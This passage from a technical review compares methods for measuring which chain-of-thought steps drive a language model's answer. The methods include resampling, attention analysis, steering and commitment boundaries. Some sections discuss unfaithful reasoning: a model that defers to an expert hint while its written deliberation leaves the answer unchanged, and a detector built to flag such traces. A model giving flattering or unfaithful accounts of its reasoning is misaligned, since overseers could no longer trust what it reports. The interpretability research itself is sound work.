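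Counterfactual importance is hard to estimate from few alternatives, as the last row of the table shows. With five alternatives, about a third of the time exactly two will succeed, and the estimate will be close to 0.38. About another third of the time, one or none will succeed, and the estimate will be 0.83 or higher. In the remaining cases it will be 0.22 or lower. The estimates average 0.50, so small samples also bias the measure upward. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten alternatives. They also write that resampling importance may overestimate the importance of sentences the model nearly always produces. In this example it underestimates the sentence's importance, because rollouts that repeat the sentence shrink the measured difference.

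Sampling error aside, the two kinds of measure capture different things. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a model that evaluates a logical expression and would get it right from any point in its trace. A step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary, and a different step in its place might have led to a wrong answer. Yet the step's advantage is zero, because the model was always going to do that work correctly. They regard this as a strength, since knowing the step doesn't help predict the answer. This seems right for finding where a model decides, because the outcome was already settled before the step. Finding which parts of the reasoning the answer depends on would require the counterfactual difference.

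### How advantages add up

The probability of success just after one step is also the probability just before the next. The advantages in a trace therefore add up to the final probability minus the initial one, and merging two adjacent steps adds their advantages together. Suppose one sentence raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80 and the next lowers it to 0.55, giving advantages of +0.30 and −0.25. If a researcher splits the trace at blank lines and both sentences fall in one step, that step's advantage is +0.05, which hides both changes. Resampling importance doesn't add up in this way, but merging hides the changes there too. The separate steps score 0.22 and 0.14 nats, while the merged step scores 0.005.

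A complete trace always matches its own answer, so the probability of that answer ends at 1, and the steps' self-advantages sum to 1 minus the starting probability. If the model had a 90% chance of giving that answer before writing anything, the self-advantages sum to only 0.10, although a single step may raise or lower the probability by more than that.

Du and colleagues use this to study hints. They took 100 anecdotes in which people describe their own behaviour and online readers judged them to be in the wrong, then asked Qwen3-1.7B whether each writer was in the wrong. In thinking mode, 58% of the model's traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its answer. When the prompt added that an expert thinks the writer is not in the wrong, that share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. In their printed example, the probability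 stays near 1 throughout the trace, even though the model writes several paragraphs weighing both sides. The share also fell among the 37 anecdotes where the model had already agreed with the expert without the hint, so changed answers don't explain the whole drop.

### Sampling error over hundreds of steps

A share estimated from n rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the true probability. At p = 0.5, this is 0.071 with 50 rollouts and 0.050 with 100. An advantage is the difference between two such shares, so its standard error is larger, at 0.100 with 50 rollouts per share and 0.071 with 100. Its 95% interval is therefore about ±0.20 with 50 rollouts and ±0.14 with 100. Du and colleagues calculate that comparing two sets of 50 can reliably detect only jumps of about 0.28 or more when p is near 0.5. Detecting a jump of 0.10 would take about 392 rollouts at every step.

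Long traces make this worse. In thinking mode, the traces for competition problems had a median of about 300 steps. Testing each step at the usual 5% level would produce around 15 false positives even if no step had an effect. Neighbouring estimates also share a set of rollouts, so an unusually successful set at one point looks like a helpful step followed by a harmful one. Corrections for multiple tests reduce false positives but require stronger evidence for each step. In Du and colleagues' simulations, a step-by-step test with the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction found at most 5% of true jumps of 0.20.

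They therefore look for changes in the whole series of estimates at once. They assume that the probability stays level for a stretch of steps, then jumps to a new level. An algorithm called PELT divides the series into stretches and gives each one a cost of

C = −[K ln p̂ + (N − K) ln(1 − p̂)]

where N is the number of rollouts in the stretch, K is the number that reached the outcome, and p̂ = K / N. It adds a penalty for every boundary and picks the division with the lowest total. Without the penalty, more boundaries would always fit the data better. Du and colleagues set it so that at most 2% of simulated traces with no real change would receive a boundary. The gain comes from pooling, since a stretch of 25 steps contains 1,250 rollouts.

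A boundary marks a consequential step if it passes two further tests: the jump must have at least a 95% probability of exceeding 0.10, and the data must place the jump at one particular step. Of the 17,310 boundaries found for self-advantage, 10,061 passed the size test and 7,563 passed both. The median jump among those 7,563 was about 0.31.

To check the method on real traces, Du and colleagues split the 50 rollouts at each point in half and looked for consequential steps in each half. Between 97% and 99% of the steps found in the first half replicated in the second, compared with 10% to 36% of steps picked by separate tests. This is good evidence that the method finds real jumps, but it misses some. In simulations, it detected 96% of jumps of 0.30 but only about half of those of 0.15.

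The method makes other errors because it assumes that the probability stays level for a stretch of steps between changes. When the probability climbed steadily over five steps in a simulation, the method attributed the climb to a single step 81% of the time. Up to 13% of thinking-mode traces show signs of such climbs, compared with about 4% to 6% for the models with thinking turned off. The method also can't detect a change that reverses at the next step, because each stretch must contain at least two points. It would probably miss the +0.30 and −0.25 changes in the earlier example even if each sentence were its own step, though Du and colleagues found that such spikes were rare.

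*Thought Anchors* has no comparable procedure for single sentences. Averaging over a whole category removes much of the noise, but the highest score of any sentence in a trace is likely to be partly due to chance. The evidence that sentence 13 of the base-16 problem matters is stronger than for most sentences, because the jump is large and the sentence's content explains it.

### Deleting and corrupting steps

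Rollouts are expensive because the model has to generate every token of every continuation. AttriCoT, a method that Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, presented at a workshop of the ICML conference, needs no new text. It removes one earlier step from a finished trace, runs the model once over what remains, and records how probable the model now finds each later step. For a later step with n tokens, the score is the average log probability

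S = (1/n) Σ ln p(token | everything before it)

AttriCoT then fits a linear model in which each earlier step adds a fixed amount to S if it is present. When the method removes steps one at a time, that amount is the drop in S. If deleting an earlier step lowers S from −0.2 to −0.5, its importance is 0.3, and the tokens of the later step are on average about 1.35 times as probable with the earlier step as without it. A trace of 144 sentences takes roughly 144 runs of the network, plus one for each sentence of the question, whereas *Thought Anchors* needed 14,400 rollouts of many tokens each.

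Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets. For each later step, they removed the earlier steps that a method ranked highest and measured how far the later step's log probability fell. AttriCoT did better in nearly every case than other methods that use similar compute, including the attention-masking method from *Thought Anchors* and language models prompted to rank the steps. On grade-school mathematics, it beat attention masking by up to 15–30%. But the test favors AttriCoT because it measures the effect of deletion on log probability, which is the quantity AttriCoT estimates. The attention-masking method measures changes in the whole distribution over tokens, without deleting any text.

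AttriCoT takes little compute because it measures only how much a later step, in the exact words the model wrote, depends on an earlier one when the rest of the trace stays fixed. It can't show that the model would have taken a different route without the earlier step, because the model never generates a new continuation. If a trace states the same result twice, deleting either statement may have little effect, and both will look unimportant. Wei and colleagues name the limits of their linear model as a weakness. The model adds up separate effects, so it can't represent a case where either of two steps would be enough.

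Nikankin and colleagues deleted individual steps or replaced them with filler such as "Let me think..." to find out what different steps contribute. They got negative results, which they attribute to the model's ability to recover the correct answer from other steps. A small effect after deleting a step is therefore weak evidence that the step did nothing when the model wrote it.

Chen and colleagues replace a step with an incorrect or incompatible one and have the model regenerate the rest of the trace. Their score, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), is high if a trace that originally succeeded then repeatedly fails. In ten problems, pruning the less important steps raised the average PNS of the rest from 0.41 to 0.88, which again suggests that many steps are redundant. But the model usually wouldn't have written the corrupted step itself, so the score depends partly on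 how well the model detects mistakes, whereas resampling compares a step with the model's own alternatives.

### Which kinds of step matter

The high counterfactual importance of planning and uncertainty management isn't specific to one model, since Bogdan and colleagues also found it in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In the original model, statements of the final answer had the lowest importance of all, and self-checking was also fairly low. Du and colleagues, who used nearly the same categories, got a partly different ranking:

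| | Bogdan and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode |
| Problems | 10 from MATH | 30 each from AIME 24, AIME 25 and GSM8K |
| Unit | Sentence | Text between blank lines |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Rollouts per step | 100 | 50 |
| Measure | Average counterfactual importance | Share of steps that are consequential |
| Highest categories | Planning, uncertainty management | Calculation and uncertainty management in correct traces, final answers in incorrect ones |

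AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and GSM8K is the set of grade-school problems. The studies agree on uncertainty management, which ranks first in correct traces on both years of AIME. Calculation ranks first only on GSM8K. With thinking mode off, self-checking and uncertainty management rank highest in correct traces, broadly across models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Consequential steps of any kind are rare, at about 2% of steps with thinking off and around 0.5% with it on, so these rankings compare small percentages.

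The main disagreement is about planning and calculation, and neither the formula linking advantage to the counterfactual difference nor the bias of the KL divergence explains it. Under the formula, advantage shrinks when the model was almost certain to take a step. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations are much more predictable than planning sentences, which often have alternatives with different meanings. Switching from counterfactual differences to advantages should therefore lower the scores of calculations more than those of plans, which is the wrong direction to explain the disagreement. The KL divergence is biased upward in small samples, but calculations have fewer alternatives, so this bias would raise their counterfactual importance.

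The similarity filter is a more likely cause. If the model writes "6 × 65536 = 393216" in one rollout and gets a digit wrong in another, the embedding model will probably rate the two sentences as nearly identical. The filter would then discard the second rollout, although a wrong digit is the most obvious way for a calculation to change the answer. Advantage has no filter, so it includes such errors. If this is right, counterfactual importance systematically underrates calculation, and part of planning's lead in *Thought Anchors* comes from how importance is measured.

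The models and settings probably also contribute. A model with 1.7 billion parameters makes more arithmetic mistakes than one with 14 billion, and sampling at a temperature of 1.0 produces unlikely tokens more often than at 0.6. Both make it less certain that a planned calculation will succeed, so more of the outcome depends on the calculation itself. Splitting at blank lines could also attribute some of the effect of planning to other categories, since "Let me convert to decimal instead" and the conversion that follows may be one step with one label.

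Du and colleagues suggest that incorrect traces have a high share of consequential final-answer steps because the model, with thinking turned off, often makes up a wrong answer at the very end instead of building toward it. Bogdan and colleagues would have had little chance to see this, because they analysed only the sentences before the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer, and under 1% of their sentences stated a final answer.

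Nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations, though computing both measures from the same rollouts would be enough to do so. Du and colleagues considered testing the counterfactual version of advantage but decided against it because there is no obvious rule for when two steps count as different. The filter in *Thought Anchors* is one such rule, and researchers could check how much the results depend on it by varying the threshold or by counting any change in a number as a difference.

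## How later steps use earlier ones inside the model

Rollouts can show that a sentence changes what the model writes later, but not how the network carries that influence forward. Inside the network, information moves between token positions only through attention, so Bogdan and colleagues also looked for important sentences in the attention weights, which they could get by running the model once over a finished trace.

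### Receiver heads

At each token position, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens up to that point. A trace of 4,208 tokens has nearly nine million such weights per head, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 heads. Bogdan and colleagues reduce each head's weights to a single number in three stages.

They first average over tokens. For each pair of sentences, they take the mean of all the weights from tokens in the later sentence to tokens in the earlier one, which gives a sentence-by-sentence matrix. Each column of this matrix holds the attention that one sentence receives from everything after it. They then take the mean of each column, using only pairs at least four sentences apart, because they want to find distant connections. Finally, they calculate the kurtosis of these column means:

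K = mean[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here x runs over the column means, μ is their average and σ is their standard deviation. The fourth power makes K large when a few values lie far from the rest. Suppose one head gives five sentences a score of 0.01 and five a score of 0.03, while another gives nine sentences 0.01 and one sentence 0.11. Both heads have an average score of 0.02, but the kurtosis is 1 for the first and about 8.1 for the second, which concentrates on one sentence.

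Bogdan and colleagues average each head's kurtosis over the 20 traces and call those with high averages "receiver heads". A sentence's receiver-head score is its column mean, averaged over the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis.

Largely the same heads concentrate their attention across different sets of problems. Kurtosis scores from half of the problems correlated with scores from the other half at r = 0.67. The top 16 heads also tend to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But the correlation between randomly selected heads is 0.45, so much of this overlap isn't specific to receiver heads.

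These heads attend most to planning, uncertainty management and self-checking sentences, and very little to calculation. Planning and uncertainty management also had the highest counterfactual importance, but self-checking scored fairly low. Later sentences may attend to a check because they refer to its result, even if that result doesn't change the answer.

The evidence that reasoning training produces receiver heads is mixed. Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the reasoning and base versions of Qwen-14B, and the most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning version. They found no such difference for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

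### Whether attention indicates influence

A head's output at a given position is a weighted sum

Σ αⱼ vⱼ

where αⱼ is the attention weight on token j and vⱼ is a list of numbers that the head computes from that token's hidden state. A weight of 0.9 has almost no effect if the corresponding v is close to zero, or if later layers ignore what the head writes. High attention is therefore compatible with no influence at all, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. They offer two kinds of evidence that receiver heads matter anyway.

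For the first, they disabled heads and measured accuracy on 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. As a control, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers, although the two sets had to overlap in some late layers.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

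Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 disabled, the gap between receiver heads and controls was significant (p = 0.02), but disabling control heads still caused about three-quarters as large a drop in performance as disabling receiver heads. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces give the model many chances to correct its errors, which would explain why it tolerates the loss of so many heads.

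This result supports the modest claim that heads with high kurtosis are more useful than others on average. It provides little evidence about the 16 heads used to score the sentences, since removing 128 heads had no clear effect. It also doesn't directly test the sentences, and a head could be useful for something other than its attention to the highest-scoring ones.

Bogdan and colleagues compared sentences' receiver-head scores, here from the top 64 heads, with each sentence's average effect on distant later sentences, as measured by resampling. The rank correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces, with a mean of 0.22. The relationship is consistent but weak, so a researcher who used attention to select the sentences with the largest effects would often choose the wrong ones. The scores do take less computation than resampling, because they require no rollouts and no further run of the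 network.

A sentence's position in the trace affects how much attention it receives from every head, which may partly explain both the agreement between heads and the link to resampling. Position could be one reason even random heads agree at 0.45. Comparing only sentences at similar positions would test this more directly than the exploratory checks that Bogdan and colleagues ran.

### Attention suppression

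To measure how much one sentence influences a later one, Bogdan and colleagues run the model over the unchanged trace but prevent every later token from attending to the earlier sentence, in all layers and heads. At each later token, they calculate the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without this block. They then average the logarithms of these divergences over the later sentence to get the effect on it.

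Wei and colleagues instead scored pairs of steps by deletion and found signs that the first and last steps of a trace have special influence.

Bogdan and colleagues intend attention suppression to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling measures the total effect. But blocking attention to sentence 12 also changes the hidden states of sentences 13 to 42, so the measured effect on sentence 43 includes indirect influence through those states. It excludes influence through the wording of sentences 13 to 42, because their text doesn't change.

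The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, with a mean rank correlation of 0.20. The correlation rose to 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart, where most influence is probably direct. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial because the measures capture partly different things and the resampling estimates are noisy. With correlations of this size, many pairs could still score high on one measure and low on the other.

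In the base-16 trace, they use attention suppression to follow how the model deals with its two conflicting answers:

| Link | Earlier sentence | Later sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 → 43 | Proposes to check the answer of 20, by converting the number or looking for a leading zero | States that the new calculation gives 19 |
| 43 → 65 | States that the new calculation gives 19 | Asks why the two answers differ |
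| 12 → 66 | Proposes the check | Suggests that leading zeros don't count |
| 32 → 46 | Finishes the conversion to decimal, 419,430 | Decides to check the calculations |
| 32 → 59 | Finishes the conversion to decimal | Confirms the result |

In the first three links, the model doubts an answer, finds a conflict and explains it. The other two connect a calculation to a later check of it. Bogdan and colleagues call this a tentative "CoT circuit", by analogy with the circuits other researchers have found inside a single forward pass.

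These links are in a different part of the trace from the one that rollouts identify. None of them includes sentence 13, the switch to decimal, which has the highest counterfactual importance. The model reaches its answer, 19, at sentence 41, so the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 leads to an explanation of an answer it has already found. That link may also depend partly on vocabulary, since both sentences mention leading zeros and blocking the first would make the phrase harder to predict in the second. The 74 sentences in the published transcript form 2,701 pairs, and Bogdan and colleagues selected these five from peaks in the matrix. The case study therefore illustrates what the method can find but doesn't measure how often such links are real.

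Attention suppression also gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. Text that refers back to a sentence remains while the model can't access the sentence, and this mismatch may change the model's predictions even if the model didn't need the sentence's content. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and therefore compare the method with resampling, which uses only text that the model wrote normally.

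### Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change

A smaller block causes less disruption. Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, first looks for places where the model may be changing course, which he calls pivots, then blocks attention only at those places. The method works on one finished trace and needs no rollouts. It scores each token position t by

P(t) = H(t) + [1 − m(t)] + 0.5 S(t)

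where H is the next-token entropy, m is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and S measures how much the average prediction differs between the five tokens before t and the five after it. (S is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.) A position scores high if the model was unsure there and its predictions shifted around that point. The method takes the eight highest-scoring positions that are at least four tokens apart.

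It then cuts the trace into chunks of 16 tokens. For each pivot and each earlier chunk, it prevents the pivot's token position from attending to that chunk and records how the model's log probabilities change there. The rest of the computation stays as it was. If s is the list of log probabilities for the whole vocabulary at the pivot, and s′ is the same list with the chunk blocked, the effect is

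δ = (s − s′) · g

where g is a direction of length 1 that points from the log probabilities at the first pivot toward those at the last. A positive δ means that the chunk pushes the model in the direction that the trace eventually took. The chunk's overall score is

Σ uₖ wₖ δₖ

summed over the pivots k. The weight u is larger for pivots with higher scores, and w reduces the contribution of a chunk that hardly supports the model's preferred token at that pivot.

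The direction g is the least intuitive part of the method. It compares next-word predictions at two distant places in the text, which may differ because a number comes next in one place and a connecting word in the other. Chang tried other ways of calculating g and got almost identical rankings on most traces. The exact formula therefore matters little, but g may still not correspond to a line of reasoning.

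Chang tested DRTC on four reasoning models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. The top 5% of chunks accounted for about 23–28% of the total influence, so influence is concentrated, but most of it comes from other chunks. In 355 of 500 MATH problems, blocking the text that the method associates with a pivot had a stronger effect than blocking a random stretch of text. Because the pivots stay fixed, this comparison supports the method's choice of earlier text but doesn't test whether the pivots are turning points. The random stretches match the chosen text in length but not in distance from the pivot, so proximity could explain some of the gap.

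Other checks give mixed support. A ranking made with four pivots instead of eight correlates with the original at only 0.34, and one made with twelve correlates at 0.73. DRTC's rankings correlate at 0.53 with those from a standard gradient-based method, but at only 0.04 with those from activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run. Chang also tested whether altering the top-ranked chunks lowered the probability of the correct answer more than altering random chunks at similar positions. It did in 74% of cases in the most favourable of several settings, after Chang had removed unstable examples.

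DRTC needs little compute, with a median of about 12 seconds per trace on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Chang leaves a direct comparison with resampling for later work. Until someone makes that comparison, a pivot is best understood as a place where the next word was uncertain and the predictions were shifting. It may or may not coincide with a jump in the probability of an answer. The narrow block also misses information that later hidden states already contain. If sentence 33 repeats the result of sentence 32, a pivot in sentence 46 can still get the number from sentence 33 when sentence 32 is blocked.

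### Steering a kind of step

Researchers can also intervene on the hidden state from which the model begins a step to find out what makes it write that kind of step. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, did this for behaviours such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. They generated traces for 500 tasks with DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models and had GPT-4o mark where each behaviour occurred. They then built a steering vector u for each layer much as Esakkiraja and colleagues did for tool calls, but they subtracted the average hidden state over the whole dataset from the average for the behaviour, and rescaled u to the typical size of a hidden state in that layer. The average for the behaviour includes the token just before the marked passage, because the model may turn toward backtracking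 before it writes "Wait".

To choose a layer, Venhoff and colleagues estimated how strongly adding u would change the next-token predictions. The estimate multiplies u by the gradient of that change, a shortcut called attribution patching. Gradients work here because the predictions come from the same forward pass, with no token sampled in between. They excluded early layers whose vectors mostly reflected the identity of individual tokens. For backtracking in the 14-billion-parameter model, they chose layer 29 of 48.

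On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing worked the same way. This is better evidence than a successful probe would be, because it shows that changing the hidden state along a direction can cause text that GPT-4o labels as backtracking. It doesn't show which earlier sentence normally moves the hidden state in that direction. The researchers also measured how often the behaviour occurred rather than which answer the model reached, so a model could have written "Wait" more often and still reached the same answer.

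### Features and circuits

A steering vector combines everything that distinguishes one behaviour from the average. For a finer description, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Training minimizes

L = reconstruction error + λ Σ |hₖ|

where hₖ is the strength of feature k and λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features. Ideally each feature has a recognizable meaning.

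Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, used such features on grade-school mathematics problems. They ran the same problem with and without three worked solutions before it, then copied selected feature values from the first run into the second. This made the correct answer more probable in Pythia-2.8B, an older model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter version. Much of the useful information was spread widely over the dictionary, beyond the features that differed most between the prompts.

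Chen, Plaat and van Stein conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in large enough models, but their experiment was narrower than that. They compared the effects of two prompts using hidden states only from layer 2, at the last token of the input, before the model had written any reasoning. They didn't trace how one written step affects the next.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes internal features while a model works through a chain of thought. Some of these features are also active when the model answers directly, while others are active only during written reasoning. Removing just the shared features had about as much effect as removing every feature active in the chain of thought, so the features found only in written reasoning contributed almost nothing more. This suggests that the model relies on much the same features whether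 or not it writes out its reasoning. The features could still play different roles in the two cases, because the test doesn't track how they interact.

Circuit tracing attempts to follow those interactions. It replaces parts of the network with an approximation made of sparse features, then draws a graph of how the features contribute to one predicted token. The weight of a link from feature s to a target t is

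A = aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the feature's activation and wₛₜ is its influence on the target in the approximate network. Since each graph explains a single next-token prediction, a long trace requires a great many of them.

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a detector for unfaithful reasoning and tested an existing method that traces every token. On a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, the existing method ran out of memory on two of their four datasets. The reasoning came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a dedicated reasoning model.

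Their own method traces only selected tokens in each sentence, chosen for high entropy and for how much replacing them changes what follows. This cut peak memory by 48–55% and the number of traced tokens by 62–69%. Even with a 69% reduction, the method would still have to trace about 1,300 tokens in an average reasoning chain from *Thought Anchors*.

To check a trace, Shen and colleagues turn each sentence's circuit into a list of numbers and link the sentences into a graph. They build a matching graph from the average hidden state of each sentence, then calculate how far apart the two graphs are. They treat a large distance as a sign of unfaithfulness. The detector was right about 69–78% of the time, depending on the dataset, and outperformed the other methods they tested.

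It is unclear what the distance measures. Shen and colleagues treat the second graph as the "external" reasoning, but it also comes from hidden states, so the method compares two internal descriptions of the same text. They also train the detector on labels from human annotators, who applied written criteria for unfaithfulness and had no independent record of what the network computed. High accuracy therefore shows that circuits help predict those labels. The detector also transferred poorly between mathematics and other subjects, and it classifies each trace as a whole, so it does not show where in the trace the model decides.

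### When an intervention changes how the model works

All these interventions assume that the network otherwise goes on working as it did before. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, a study from Brown University, show that this assumption can fail. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers and put its reasoning into a fixed format, in which 111 + 435 becomes

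111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

They then changed the second 511 to 611. If the model calculates the next number from the text just before it, the model should write 641 instead of 541. It did so in only 21.1% of 256 additions. The average across five kinds of step was 39.3%.

When Kang and colleagues changed both copies of 511, the model wrote the altered sum every time, so it evidently uses the written number when the copies agree. When they disagree, it mostly gets the result from elsewhere, probably by working it out from the original question.

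To find out how the change happens, Kang and colleagues altered hidden states instead of text, one layer at a time. When they did this in layers 5 to 19, the sum usually reflected the altered number. In earlier or later layers, the model mostly kept the original sum. They infer that the early layers detect the inconsistency, so the rest of the network can compensate, and that the sum is already fixed in the last layers.

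They tested this explanation by fixing the attention weights. They recorded weights from 20 other additions with no alterations and forced the model to use them on the altered problems. As a control, they repeated this with weights from 20 additions that contained an alteration.

| What they changed | Attention | Runs that gave the altered sum |
|---|---|---|
| First 511 | Free to adjust | 9.4% |
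| Second 511 | Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Both copies | Free to adjust | 100% |
| Second 511 | Fixed to weights from unaltered runs | 73.3% |
| Second 511 | Fixed to weights from altered runs | 14.7% |

The same change to the same step makes the reasoning look largely unfaithful or largely faithful, depending on the attention weights. The control shows that fixing the weights isn't enough to produce the higher figure, because the weights have to come from runs without an error. This supports the view that the model normally uses the written number and shifts its attention away when the number looks wrong. But fixed weights from other problems are artificial, so 73.3% doesn't measure how the model behaves without this intervention.

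Kang and colleagues also let the model continue after an alteration and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer by adding a step that cancelled the error (10.0%) or by replacing the wrong sum at the end (13.3%). These last two patterns suggest that the model had already worked out the answer in another way. The open corrections are ambiguous, because a model might repair a step using either the step's own arithmetic or a final sum it had already worked out.

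This affects how to interpret the other methods that change or block a step. When attention suppression removes a sentence, each head's remaining weights must still add up to 1, so the head puts more weight on other tokens, and later layers can compensate further. A small effect may therefore mean that the model never used the sentence, or that it originally did but relied on other information once the sentence was gone. Large effects can also mislead, since Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which altering a normally unimportant part of a network activated a dormant pathway and changed the output.

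Three-digit addition makes this kind of compensation easier, because a model can often do the sum without writing anything down. On a problem it can't solve directly, the model has fewer other ways to reach the answer, so it should depend more on its text. Kang and colleagues still expect some compensation on harder tasks, where each step may be easy enough for the model to do without the written version.

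## When the answer becomes fixed

In some of Kang and colleagues' additions, the model seemed to have its answer before it wrote the steps that should have produced it. To find out when a model has its answer, researchers need a test, and the tests in use establish different things. At a given point in a trace, any of these four claims might be true:

- The outcome is predictable, because nearly all rollouts from this point end in the same answer.
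- The answer is available, meaning that the model gives it if someone stops the trace here.
- The model's preference among the possible answers has stopped changing.
- No later step could change the answer.

Suppose a model gets 347 × 86 right in 99% of attempts, and one attempt reads:

> 347 × 80 = 27,760
>
> 347 × 6 = 2,082
>
> 27,760 + 2,082 = 29,842
>
> Check: 350 × 86 = 30,100, and 30,100 − 258 = 29,842

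The outcome is predictable before the first line, but the product isn't available yet. A small model that had to answer immediately would probably get some digits wrong, because it can't do all the multiplying and carrying in one forward pass. The product becomes available after the second or third line, depending on whether the model can do the addition without writing it down.

Whether the preference has settled depends on which answers are available. If the question were only whether the product is even, the model could favour "yes" from the start without ever calculating the product, because 86 is even.

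The last claim is never strictly true, because someone could add "Wait, the question says 68, not 86" after the final line, and the model might well start again. A weaker version, which counts only the steps the model would write itself, nearly follows from predictability. If 1% of attempts fail, at most 2% can pass through a point where failure is at least as likely as success, because at least half of those attempts would then fail. So even before the model has calculated anything, its own later steps will rarely put the answer to 347 × 86 in doubt.

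### Convergence of rollouts

Bogdan and colleagues stopped analysing a trace in *Thought Anchors* once more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. With 100 rollouts per sentence, at least 99 have to agree. If the true probability of that answer were only 97%, all 100 would still agree about 5% of the time. The cut-off suits their purpose of leaving out sentences that had little left to influence. It would fail as a test of when the model has worked out its answer, because it would put that point before the first line of the multiplication.

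Convergence also depends on how random the sampling is. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, makes the test circular. A greedy rollout from any point in a greedy trace reproduces the rest of that trace, so all rollouts agree from the first token, regardless of what the model has worked out.

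### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues test whether the answer is available. They cut each trace after every sentence, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and add the opening words of a final answer. The model then completes the answer with its most probable tokens, and they record its confidence pᵢ after sentence i. Their commitment boundary is

i* = the sentence i with the largest value of pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

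They also sort the sentences into stages, using a threshold halfway between the confidence without any reasoning, p₀, and the confidence after the full trace, pₙ:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

The model has no guess at or below τ. Above τ, it has a final guess if its answer matches the one it gives after the full trace, and a mid-guess if they differ. The labels don't depend on whether the answer is correct.

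Scalena and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B on mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA Diamond). In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of the trace's tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After the boundary, confidence stayed above τ for the rest of every trace.

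The ratio of 4.6 is the main evidence for a sharp transition, because even a smooth trace has a largest rise. The choice of traces also matters. Scalena and colleagues dropped those where the model was already correct without reasoning, and those where the full trace raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, so all the remaining traces had a large overall rise. They also dropped traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as can happen with 420 and 49. This removed about 9% of traces on average but 57% of gemma's on AIME.

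The definition of confidence is also unclear. In the main text, pᵢ appears to be the probability of the most likely next token, whichever answer that token begins. In an appendix, it is the probability of the first token of the eventual answer. Under the main text's definition, the largest rise in pᵢ could occur when the model becomes confident in an intermediate guess. This doesn't seem to have happened in the AIME traces kept from gpt-oss-20b, since cutting them at the boundary always reproduced the eventual answer.

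Mid-guesses suggest that the reasoning before the boundary contributes to the answer. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with at least one mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final guess. Different traces of the same problem also shared most of their mid-guesses, so the model seems to consider mostly the same wrong answers each time.

Scalena and colleagues call the sentences after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. Words such as "Wait" and "But" open sentences about as often after the boundary as before it. To test the two sides separately, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to five in either direction, then made the model answer:

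| Numbers changed | Original answer survives, changes before the boundary | Original answer survives, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary matters more in this test, but the comparison is uneven. When Scalena and colleagues changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so no later sentence could correct the errors. When they changed the later numbers, they left the first part intact, and that part alone would have produced the original answer every time. Changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so text after the boundary can change the outcome. Left unaltered, that text had little effect on the answers they elicited, but they caution that it may serve other purposes.

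### Finding the boundary while the model writes

Forcing an answer after every sentence is expensive, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to predict the stage of each sentence from hidden states. Their attention probe takes the hidden state h at the last token of each sentence and combines those from a window of recent sentences:

c = Σ αⱼ W hⱼ, with αⱼ proportional to exp(w · hⱼ)

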